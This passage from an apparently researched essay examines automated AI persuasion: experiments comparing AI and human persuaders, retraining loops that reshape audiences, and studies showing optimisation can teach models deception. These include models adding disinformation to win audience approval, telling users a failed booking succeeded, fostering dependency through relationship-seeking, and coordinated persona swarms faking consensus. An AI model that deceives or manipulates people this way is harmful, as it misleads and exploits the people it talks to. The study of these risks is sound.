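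All the persuaders in the experiments were strangers to the people they talked with, so the experiments did not test an advantage that one person may have. A friend or a family doctor can draw on trust that neither a canvasser nor a chatbot has. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows.

AI also looks less dominant when an opponent can reply in front of an audience. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model formally debated human experts, with five raters judging each debate. It won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. The two studies used different measures, so they don't contradict each other. But in a private chat, nobody else checks the persuader's claims or argues the other side, which may considerably help a persuader who makes claims quickly.

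### Coaching and speed limits

After the first experiment, the researchers gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what AI would have said at key moments. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

The 56 debaters in the first experiment could hardly have learned much from their own results, because they held only about 18 conversations each (1,030 in total). If ratings vary by about 15 points for reasons unrelated to the persuader, as they did in the levers study, a debater's average over 18 conversations has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The true differences between human persuaders had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. An excellent record was therefore mostly luck, and a debater who changed style after a poor one was mostly reacting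 to noise. Over 18,000 conversations, the standard error falls to about 0.1 points.

The debaters couldn't imitate the AI's example, though it should have been more useful. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote 59 words at a time and took 110 seconds.

To test whether message length and speed mattered, the researchers limited one version of the AI to about 55 words a message and made it wait about 92 seconds before replying. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, to the level of the coached debaters, who trailed the unrestricted AI by 4.1 points. Information density fell by about two-thirds, to 12 claims per conversation. Persuadees rated the strength of the limited version's arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only half as much.

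AI's lead seems to come from how much it can say in the time available, although the experiment changed length and speed together and can't separate their effects. Part of the human delay came from the software, which prevented human persuaders from pasting in text or typing before the other person had replied. A canvasser with prepared answers would probably have trailed the AI by less.

### A fixed policy with a borrowed lesson

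The AI did not learn to persuade during any of these experiments, so all the results compare experienced humans with a fixed policy.

The limited version did adjust to its own record in one respect, which was length. Models obeyed the word limit only loosely, so the researchers reset it every day. If E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected, the new target is

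(E − pM) / (1 − p)

If E is 51 words, a model that averaged 61 words in the first half would get a target of 41 for the second half. The researchers designed this loop to make the comparison fair, but the same kind of loop could have been used to increase persuasion.

The policy still benefited from other people's conversations, because its instructions used strategies that had done well in the levers study and in Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments. Each model therefore began its first conversation with instructions based on tens of thousands of earlier ones.

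A person can learn the same lesson, but it may not help them persuade. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they relied more on stories, values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those built around information. Persuaders chose their own approaches, so this is weak evidence about whether using more facts would make any one of them more persuasive. Still, it fits the result of the speed limit, since people who can type only a few facts can make little use of knowing that many facts persuade.

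### Ten months later

In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the researchers asked persuadees from the first three experiments for their opinions again, and 2,782 answered.

| Persuader | Effect straight after (pp) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (pp) | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

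AI was still ahead by 1.5 percentage points. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave.

Persuasive effects fade, which makes it much harder to learn which strategies produce lasting change. If the difference between two strategies shrank in the same proportion as AI's overall effect, a 1-point difference would become about 0.15 points, and detecting it would take roughly 900,000 conversations instead of 19,600. A person would need 82 years to hold that many. The system that holds 100,000 a day would need nine days, followed by a ten-month wait to measure the lasting change.

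### Call centres and campaigns

A single canvasser may be the wrong comparison, though, because organisations also hold thousands of conversations a day, pool the results and revise their scripts. Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, studied an American call centre where more than 730 people sold television, phone and internet packages. Each seller took an average of 62 calls a week, or about 45,000 across the company. The company assigned calls to sellers at random and tracked the revenue from each one, so it had much of what it needed to learn which approaches sold best.

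The sales team's lessons still spread slowly. Sellers at the 75th percentile brought in about 70% more revenue per call than those at the 25th, in part because the stronger sellers knew techniques that others didn't, such as what to offer a customer who failed a credit check. Sellers could identify the top performers and thought they would be willing to help, but many felt too awkward to ask. One spoke of an "intimidation factor".

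The researchers then paired sellers at random and gave some pairs a worksheet and a structured meeting about their calls. Revenue per call rose by 24% during the four weeks of meetings, and sales were still 15% to 20% higher 20 weeks later. Bonuses for pairs who raised their joint sales brought a 13% increase that disappeared afterwards. The company already had this knowledge, but it was spread across hundreds of people. A language model avoids this problem because an update to the policy applies to every later conversation.

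Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign came closer to an automated loop. As Nickerson (2025) describes in *Persuasion and Persistence*, the campaign paired similar voters in 19 states and randomly chose one of each pair to receive a call from a volunteer. Volunteers completed 54,649 calls in 33 days. At that pace, 19,600 calls would take about 12 days. Among voters who chose between the two parties, a completed call raised Obama's share by 5.3 percentage points two to five days later. Most of this effect seemed to remain after six to ten weeks, although that estimate is very imprecise, and no effect was detectable after 12 weeks.

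The campaign had far more conversations than outcomes, because it had to survey people separately to learn how they would vote, and only about 9% answered. By a rough calculation, about 3,500 people had the conversation and took the survey. At that rate, collecting 19,600 outcomes would take about six months. An automated system would face the same shortage of outcomes if its operator wanted votes rather than ratings at the end of a chat.

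The experiment compared a call with no call, so it couldn't show which arguments worked. But the campaign learned from the results which kinds of voter were easiest to persuade, and used the resulting scores to guide its television, online and volunteer targeting. Campaigns also pool results when they test advertisements. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed an archive of tests by 51 campaigns on more than 500,000 respondents.

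Against an organisation, then, the automated system's lead is much smaller than against one person. For the properties that concern learning and cost, the comparison looks like this:

| Property | One person | Call centre or campaign | Automated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for 19,600 conversations | About 650 days | 3 to 12 days | Under 5 hours |
| Record of outcomes | Memory and notes | Sales figures, call sheets or surveys | Transcripts linked to measured outcomes |
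| Random choice of strategy | Hard to keep to | Possible, with training | Automatic |
| Spread of a lesson | Only to people the person tells | Days or weeks | As soon as the operator updates the policy |
| Consistency | Varies from day to day | Varies between workers | One policy everywhere, including its mistakes |
| Main cost | Wages | Wages, training and management | Software and computing |
| Fatigue | Needs rest | Works in shifts | None |

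These are differences of degree. A system with 50 users a day would learn more slowly than the call centre, and an organisation could close some of the gaps by measuring more and training its staff better. Large differences can still change what is practical. In the nine weeks before an election, a campaign could run about five tests of 12 days each, while the system could run more than 300 if over six million people were willing to chat with it.

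People need sleep and days off, but fatigue within a session seems to matter little. Human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments often held several conversations in a row, and their effectiveness didn't decline.

A canvasser who misquotes a figure misleads perhaps 30 people that day, but a widely used policy, applied consistently, repeats the same mistake to everyone for whom it is relevant. One policy can also be used to run several coordinated personas, which makes it seem that several people independently agree on the same mistake.

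The comparison of costs depends on results as well as wages. At 14 minutes each, 19,600 conversations take about 4,600 hours, which would cost £640,000 at the canvassers' rate. An automated system avoids that cost, but its conversations may bring in less. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese lender that used both people and software to phone borrowers who had missed payments. For small debts that the software kept permanently, the value of repayments after a month, as a share of the amount overdue, was 9 percentage points lower than with human callers. Even after deducting callers' wages, the software was less cost-effective except on smaller debts, where it roughly matched people.

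That software dates from around 2021 and had a much narrower range than current language models, so its poor results are mainly of historical interest. Two findings may still be relevant, though. Borrowers were less likely to promise the software that they would pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may feel less obliged to a machine. That could matter less in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where the people being persuaded didn't know what they were talking to and had made no promise.

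The lender also ran old and new versions of its software side by side and assigned cases to them at random. The best upgrade raised repayments over the first five days by 3 percentage points. But it left harder cases for the human callers who took over on the sixth day, and they collected 3 points less. An optimisation loop that counted only the first five days would have recorded a gain, even though the later loss cancelled it out.

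### Refusals and changes of mind

Suppose the imaginary charity wants to announce a rich donor who doesn't exist. If it employs 100 canvassers, it has to ask 100 people to lie. Some will refuse, and all of them will know that the charity asked.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, measured how often people and AI models refuse instructions to cheat. Participants rolled dice, earned more for higher reported numbers, and wrote instructions for a person or an AI model to report the rolls. According to a release of the same name from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, human agents followed instructions to cheat outright 42% of the time, although they earned a bonus for obeying, and GPT-4 followed them 93% of the time. In a tax game, the figures were 26% for people and 61% for the model.

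Those models date from 2023 and 2024. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested whether newer agents followed regulations, and its results do not support a simple ranking of people above machines. When a rule required something and there was no other incentive, most models complied every time. Adding information about penalties made them comply less. Pressure from the organisation could make an obedient agent break the rules, and employees could also get a disobedient agent to follow them again.

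Developers now try to train models to refuse some requests. Under *Claude's constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, discusses the constitution. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

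If such training works, the charity's system refuses to invent the donor in all 10,000 conversations, which is better than most groups of canvassers would manage. If the training fails, the system may lie in all of them. Each canvasser decides separately whether to refuse, so the charity can't overturn all their refusals at once. If a model refuses, the charity can look for another that complies and use it in every conversation.

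The charity may never have to order the false announcement, because software told to maximise donations may arrive at it by trial and error. Köbis and colleagues also varied how people delegated the dice reports. About 95% were honest when they reported their own rolls, about 75% when they had to write explicit rules for the machine, and about 15% when they only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit. An operator who tells a learning system to maximise donations is in much the same position as someone setting that dial. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, however, there was no clear evidence that they asked machines for more cheating than they asked of humans, so the temptation seems to come from being able to leave the method vague.

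Automated persuasion makes accountability harder to assign, even though it leaves better evidence. A canvasser who lies has chosen to, and an employer can identify the canvasser. An automated system's transcripts show exactly what it said, but no person chose the words. The people it talks to are also unlikely to report false claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

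A person's conscience can weaken with practice, because arguing a case also persuades the person arguing. *Self-Persuasion* examined international debating competitions that assign sides at random. Debaters came to hold factual beliefs that favoured their side and grew more confident in its position, and an hour of exchanging arguments didn't remove the effect. A canvasser who pleads for the charity for months may become less likely to question it. Obama's volunteers began as supporters, and their script suggested they read out only the points they believed most firmly.

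A canvasser has to listen, and the people they talk to sometimes have the better argument. A canvasser who repeatedly hears the same sound objection may drop a claim, complain to the charity or resign. A language model may concede the point within a conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights and instructions. If the system learns only from outcomes, an objection can change later conversations only by changing the measured outcomes. For example, if a donor shows that one of the charity's figures is wrong, a canvasser may stop using it out of embarrassment, but such a system keeps using it as long as the people who hear it keep giving. This is the clearest difference in kind between the system and human persuaders, whether one person or a call centre.

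## How the system changes the people it learns from

A system that learns only from outcomes depends on the people who supply them, and its conversations change those people. Someone who donated last week because of a deadline may ignore the next one, and someone who found the first chat annoying may never open a second. What the policy does today therefore changes the data it learns from tomorrow. This change, called self-induced shift, drives the audience loop.

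*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two ways a system can change the data it learns from. It can change who uses it, as when inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away. It can also change how the same people respond, as when seeing a false story once makes it more believable the next time. Neither kind of change is always bad. For example, a collision alarm is meant to make its own predictions false by prompting people to avoid the crash.

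### A tactic that wears out

In an invented example, a charity contacts the same 100 people four times. Tactic A, an urgent appeal, gets a donation from 10% of them at first contact and from half as many at each repeat. Tactic B, a plain account of what the money buys, gets a donation from 8% every time.

| Tactic | 1st contact | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Donations per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
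| A | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 18.75 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |

In a test on people contacted for the first time, tactic A does better. About 3,200 people per tactic are enough to detect A's lead reliably, so the charity could have a result within a day. Testing more new people would only make the charity more confident in A, which is the wrong tactic.

A bandit algorithm that counts every contact equally will eventually correct the mistake, but it may take a while. If every contact is a person's first or second, tactic A averages more than 8% as long as over 60% of contacts are with new people. A fast-growing system could therefore keep choosing A, and the damage would show up only when it starts to run out of new people.

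The charity might do better still by using A once and B afterwards, which brings in 34 donations if only A becomes less effective with repetition. But if one urgent appeal also lowers B's later success rate from 8% to 7%, the total is 31, and B alone is better. To find out whether it does, the charity has to follow the same people through several contacts.

### Retraining on data the policy has shaped

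Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out the standard mathematical treatment of this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using that model. Repeated retraining follows the rule

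θ_(t+1) = arg min E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_t)

where Z is one recorded case, such as a person and what they did, and the loss ℓ is the penalty for getting that case wrong. The operator collects data under the current model, finds the model that would have done best on those data, deploys it and starts again. A stable point is a model that this procedure returns unchanged. The optimum is the model with the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself, and it can be a different model.

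One of their examples, about a biased coin, also applies to donors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the people on a list have given before, and 60% of them would give again if the system had no influence. Of the other half, 40% would give. The system predicts a donation rate of 50% plus θ for past donors and 50% minus θ for the rest. It also puts more effort into people with higher predictions, which changes the actual rates to 60% plus 0.3θ for past donors and 40% minus 0.3θ for the rest.

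The first round of training gives θ = 10 points. Using that model adds 3 points to the real difference, so the second round gives 13, the third 13.9, and the sequence settles at 10/(1 − 0.3), or about 14.3 points. There, the predictions of 64.3% and 35.7% are exactly right, partly because using the system has increased the real difference.

At the optimum of 10/(1 − 0.6) = 25 points, the system predicts 75% and 25%, while the true rates are 67.5% and 32.5%. These predictions are less accurate as probabilities, but the average squared error falls slightly, from 0.230 to 0.225, because people have become easier to predict. A system that took full account of its own influence would therefore push the two groups further apart than one that only retrained.

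Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount, β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. Each round of retraining leaves at most εβ/γ of the previous distance to the stable point. In the donor example, 30% of the distance remains after each round. So retraining converges when the audience reacts only mildly to changes in the model.

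When the audience reacts strongly, retraining may never settle. In one example, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1. Something similar could happen with an appeal that works only while it is rare. The system would use it on everyone until it stopped working, then drop it, and after a while the appeal would work again.

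Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, showed that retraining can converge even when the model's influence is strong. Hardt assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. If f* is this stable signal and f_t the current prediction, the average outcome is αf* + βf_t, where β is now the strength of the model's influence. A penalty δ on large predictions gives

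f_(t+1) = (αf* + βf_t) / (1 + δ)

which converges whenever the size of β is less than 1 + δ. With β = 1.5 and no penalty, the predictions run away. With δ = 3, the remaining error shrinks to 37.5% each round, and the predictions settle at a fixed fraction of the stable signal. They are too small but still rank the options correctly, provided the influence is equally strong for all of them.

A negative β describes self-defeating influence, as when drivers jam a recommended road or a tactic becomes less effective with use. Hardt's result lets an operator estimate β from three successive models. Suppose that, with no penalty, the predicted success rate for a tactic goes from 10% to 7% and then to 8.5%. The second change is −0.5 times the first, so β is −0.5, and further retraining would bring the rate towards 8%. The calculation fails if the way the audience responds changes between rounds,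 and noise in real data would make the estimate less precise.

### A stable policy can be a bad one

If the charity records only first contacts, every round of training compares tactic A's 10% with tactic B's 8% and selects A again, even though A brings in about 13 fewer donations per 100 people than B.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable points lie close to the optimum when the loss is well behaved and the data are not very sensitive to the model. But they assume that using the same model twice produces the same data, whereas tactic A gets 10% the first time and 5% the second. Their strongest results also require a strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped) loss, which language models don't have. A later survey, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), covers extensions to responses that develop over time and to people who lose trust after inaccurate predictions. Retraining also converges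 in those settings, under further conditions.

Even the true optimum can harm people if the loss leaves out harms to them. If the loss counts only missed donations, a person's annoyance, false beliefs or regret affect it only when they reduce donations. Retraining can therefore settle on a policy that continues to harm people.

### Rewards for changing people

The learning process can reward a system for changing its audience even if the operator never intended that. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that the learning algorithm can detect. They tested this with a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. An agent trained only for immediate reward should never cooperate, and most ordinary training methods produced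 agents that didn't cooperate.

The researchers then trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the resulting agents cooperated, although the reward was the same as before. Agents that had cooperated earlier were in a better position at selection time, so they survived.

An operator does much the same when it runs several versions of a policy, each with its own audience, and keeps the most successful one. A version that has made its audience easier to persuade will look better at persuading. In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues found that this selection made predictions more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further. The readership typically collapsed to a single type of person. The simulation was designed to allow such changes, so the result shows only that selection can speed them up.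 Rotating the competing systems between audiences nearly removed the effect in the simple game but didn't work well in the news service.

It is also unclear which of a person's judgements a system should serve when it can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now would rate this at −100, but once converted he would rate each further step of the same treatment at +100. If a system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after the second step and positive from the third, so the system converts him if it plans over at least three steps. If Bob has already been converted when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him that way. Asking him again later may not help, since he may confirm his new preferences.

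Planning only one step ahead isn't a reliable solution either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts attention now but reduces trust later, so only a system that looks ahead will avoid it. The charity's tactic A has the same problem. But a system that looks ahead can also benefit from changing people. Suppose tactic C persuades only 3% of people to donate at first contact but makes people more receptive, so that 12% donate at each later contact. It brings in 39 donations over four contacts and beats both A and B from the third contact on. Whether that is welcome depends on how C works. It might give people honest accounts of where their money went, or it might make lonely people feel that the system is their friend, and the donation record would be the same either way.

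Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each rule either left some incentive for undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. The most cautious rule allows a policy only if every possible version of the person prefers it to having no system, and in Bob's case the only policy it allows is doing nothing.

### Four weeks with the same AI

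The best experimental evidence on how people change under repeated contact comes from the month-long UK AI Security Institute trial that Gausen described. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports it in full. Researchers asked 2,028 British adults to chat with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

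The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity directly to create five versions, from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have life experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. Each participant got one version at random and discussed either personal matters or British policy with it.

In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding AI on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking AI slightly less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding AI more engaging. They rated the two as equally helpful throughout.

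Attachment, by contrast, grew. Each week the researchers measured what they call separation distress by asking people how sad they felt when their conversations ended. It was 6 points higher on average with relationship-seeking AI. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Over the same month, people felt less and less understood by the AI.

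Relationship-seeking AI also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. About 23% of participants showed a pattern the researchers associate with dependency, in which they wanted the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern. There was no detectable benefit to emotional or social health over the month.

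Engagement, attachment and demand for more all peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, somewhat above that of the typical model released in 2025. Strong relationship-seeking put people off. A system that adjusted its level by trial and error could probably find the peak without anyone looking for it.

A system that learned from first-session ratings would overestimate how much people will like a warm policy later on. It would still have chosen the warm versions if it had waited longer for the ratings, because they were still ahead after 20 sessions. An operator that counted return visits might favour them even more, given the rise in demand. The models in this trial didn't learn from their users or try to persuade them of anything, so the trial shows how an audience changes under a fixed policy.

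Repeated contact may also weaken the other influences on a person. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied AI that habitually affirms its users' views. After three weeks, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. Friends often point out bad arguments, so someone who consults them less will hear fewer objections to the next attempt at persuasion.

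### Resistance, and who stays

People can also learn to distrust a persuader. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this by having people take advice from AI models over a series of questions. In the final round, people agreed 90% of the time with models that had always argued for the true answer, and 55% of the time with models that had argued for it only half the time.

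The researchers interpret this mainly as a loss of trust in the unreliable models. The reliable ones did improve on the 74% that AI models achieved at first contact, but that figure includes some conversations in which the model argued for a false answer, so it is an imperfect baseline. Human advisers with a good record barely improved, from 50% to 51%. A false claim can thus make people less likely to agree with a persuader later, but a system that treats each conversation separately will not account for that effect.

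The 2026 field experiment by Velez and colleagues found neither growing influence nor growing resistance. A chatbot covertly argued for or against basic income, and seven weekly surveys showed no detectable effect at any point and no clear upward trend. But the subject came up in an average of only 3.0 conversations per person when the chatbot argued for basic income and 1.8 when it argued against, which is too few to reveal much about repetition. In a separate test, the researchers directed people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and about 60% of the effect on their views remained three weeks later. If a system talks to the same people again within weeks, it may therefore have already shifted their views, leaving less room for further change.

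The *Talk2AI* (2026) dataset should help separate these effects. It contains more than 30,000 conversational turns with 770 Italian adults, who took part in four waves and answered questions about persuasion after each session.

Some people respond to an irritating system by leaving, and their absence can make its results look better. Suppose a charity's system repeatedly contacts 500 receptive people, who donate 12% of the time, and 400 sceptics, who donate 4% of the time. Half of the remaining sceptics leave after each contact. The first contact brings 76 donations from 900 people, a success rate of 8.4%. The fourth brings 62 donations from 550 people, or 11.3%. The success rate has risen by a third, although donations have fallen and nobody has become more persuadable.

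The charity can avoid this error by dividing donations by all 900 people it started with. But the policy may still drift towards whatever suits those who stay, because they supply all the new conversations. Experiments rarely capture this process. A charity's audience is free to leave, but Velez and colleagues paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, and 89% of participants in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial completed it.

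### Friends, control groups and rivals

People also tell each other what they have heard, which distorts the comparison with a control group. Suppose a charity's conversations raise the donation rate by 4 percentage points. Half of the control group then hear the argument from friends, which raises their donation rate by 2 points and the control group's average by 1. The charity measures an effect of 3 points instead of 4, and needs about 1.8 times as many people to detect it.

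The error can also go in the other direction. If people in both groups hear from friends that the rich donor in the appeal doesn't exist, they may stop giving, and comparing the groups can miss the loss.

One remedy is to randomise whole towns, so that most friends are in the same group. This makes the estimate much less precise, because people in the same town resemble each other. With 1,000 people per town and a correlation of 0.01 between neighbours' outcomes, the charity would need about 11 times as many people as if it randomised individuals.

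Other persuasion systems change the audience too. Suppose a rival charity starts using tactic A on the same people and makes them less responsive to all charities, so that B's success rate also halves with each contact. B now brings in 8, 4, 2 and 1 donations, or 15 in total, compared with 18.75 for A. The charity had a good reason for restraint when no one else was contacting its audience, but the rival has removed that reason. Competition may also reward deception, which the next section discusses.

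When several systems retrain at once, each one's data depend on all their policies. According to the survey *Performative Prediction*, researchers have proved that such systems can still converge to stable points under suitable conditions. In this example, the outcome is stable if both charities use A or both use B, because neither gains by switching alone. Both would do better with B than with A.

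### Many personas in one community

In the cases described so far, each person knew they were hearing from one system. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) considers what happens when one operator runs many AI agents that appear to be different people. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

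The proposed mechanism is false consensus. The agents spread a claim through several communities and like each other's posts, so that it seems to have wide support. People then adjust their views more to what they think their peers believe than to the evidence. Some repeat the claim, which gives it real supporters.

Supporters controlled by one operator could mislead a reader who reasons sensibly but believes they are independent. Suppose each person in a community is 1.5 times as likely to support a claim if it is true as if it is false. Ten independent supporters multiply the odds that the claim is true by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 98%. If one operator controls all ten, they provide no more evidence than one supporter, so the reader's confidence should rise only to 60%.

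The social part of the mechanism has some experimental support. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports an effect of this kind in a text chat about healthy eating, where participants watched a second AI agent accept the persuader's argument. But a short chat with one companion is very different from a community that someone has infiltrated for months.

Schroeder and colleagues say that much of their argument is a forecast, and they call the harms to democracy "conditional claims". The evidence they present is narrower. Language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratories, deepfakes appeared in several election campaigns in 2024, and networks of websites seem to publish propaganda mainly for AI developers' web crawlers to collect. Their main example of a large covert campaign on social media, run by people in 2016, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.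 They report no case of an autonomous swarm creating a false consensus and changing what a community believed. They also expect some people to respond by moving to smaller groups or relying more on verified news outlets, which would weaken the effect.

The learning is the most speculative part. The *Science* article suggests that swarms may come to run millions of small tests and spread the most successful messages at machine speed. In the article's preprint, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) wrote that human operators would still steer swarms in the near term, and that even self-optimising swarms couldn't improve without measurable feedback. Likes and replies are the easiest feedback to collect, but a swarm produces many of them itself. To learn which messages had worked, an operator would have to separate real people's reactions from those of its own agents and any rival's agents.

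## Deception and other behaviour that optimisation can produce

A persuasion system can learn to deceive people even if its operator never asks it to. Training reinforces whatever behaviour came before a high outcome signal, and that signal usually doesn't measure whether the system told the truth or whether the conversation benefited the person.

### A cost that nobody records

Suppose people ask the imaginary charity's system how much of their money reaches children. The true answer is 80p in the pound, but the model sometimes writes that every penny does. Donors give £10 each, and half of them give again a year later. A quarter of the misled donors find out the truth before then, ask for their money back and never give again.

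| Per 1,000 conversations | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Donors on the day | 100 | 120 |
| Donations on the day | £1,000 | £1,200 |
| Refunds | £0 | −£300 |
| Donations a year later | £500 | £450 |
| Total | £1,500 | £1,350 |

The false answer costs the charity £150, but the system records only the donations on the day, so training makes it more likely to give that answer. If each donation earns a reward of 1, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of the false answer by about 1.5 when the penalty β for drifting from the original model is 0.05, and by about 7.4 when β is 0.01.

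Recording outcomes for a year would correct this only if more than one in six misled donors discovered the truth, because only then would the false answer raise less than the true one. If nobody found out, the false answer would raise £1,800. Even the complete accounts leave out the donors' own losses. About 20 people in every 1,000 gave £10 because of something false, and most of them never find out.

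### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition for an audience's approval has this effect on language models. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each task they used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to stay faithful to this source material.

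GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters drawn from a collection of short biographies. The paper's examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. For each character, the model read two competing messages, wrote what the character thought of them, and picked one.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages from the same source, and the software trains it to imitate the one that most of the audience preferred. This resembles the fine-tuning on successful conversations that did so little in the levers study, but here the same audience compares two messages about the same product, which removes much of the noise. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the audience's thoughts. It adds this term to the loss:

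−λ Σ log π_θ(t_i | a, m_1, m_2)

where t_i is what audience member i thought, a is the source material, m_1 and m_2 are the two messages, and λ is 1. A thought can identify the part of a pitch that appealed to someone, while a choice only shows which pitch won.

The paper's summary pairs each gain in success with an increase in harm:

| Task | Reported gain | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Reported harm | Share of messages with that harm, before and after |
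|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 56.3% | 14.0% more deceptive marketing | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 54.9% | 22.3% more disinformation | 5.7% to 7.0% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 57.5% | 188.6% more disinformation | 1.7% to 4.8% |

The gains are percentage points above a 50-50 split, while the harms are relative increases from low starting rates, so a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing means about three more deceptive pitches in every 1,000.

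The sales and election rows also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% gain in sales came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised its deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from Llama with text feedback, which raised its sales by 5.9 points. In elections, the 4.9% gain came from Llama and the 22.3% rise from Qwen. Only the social media figures come from a single model, Qwen with text feedback.

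That is also the only one of the three increases that clearly exceeds chance. If the 1,024 messages in each set are independent, the rise in social media disinformation is about 4 standard errors, compared with 1.2 for elections and 0.5 for sales. The paper's error estimates come from repeating the judging three times, so they don't include chance variation in which products and candidates were tested.

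The evidence for a general tendency comes more from the overall pattern. El and Zou looked for five kinds of harm, including populist language and encouragement of unsafe acts, and found that the rate of harm rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of harm, model and method. Both exceptions were in Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell even as the posts became more popular.

The judge, GPT-4o, counted a message as disinformation only if it contained a number that was not in the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post put the figure at 80. In an example of deceptive marketing, a pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

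El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The trained models again won more contests. Populist language rose by an average of 19% and deceptive marketing by 18%, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%. Evidently, the harms that training produces depend on which audience provides the feedback.

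### Learning whom to mislead

A model that knows something about each person can also learn to mislead only some of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B, now a very old model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking software failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

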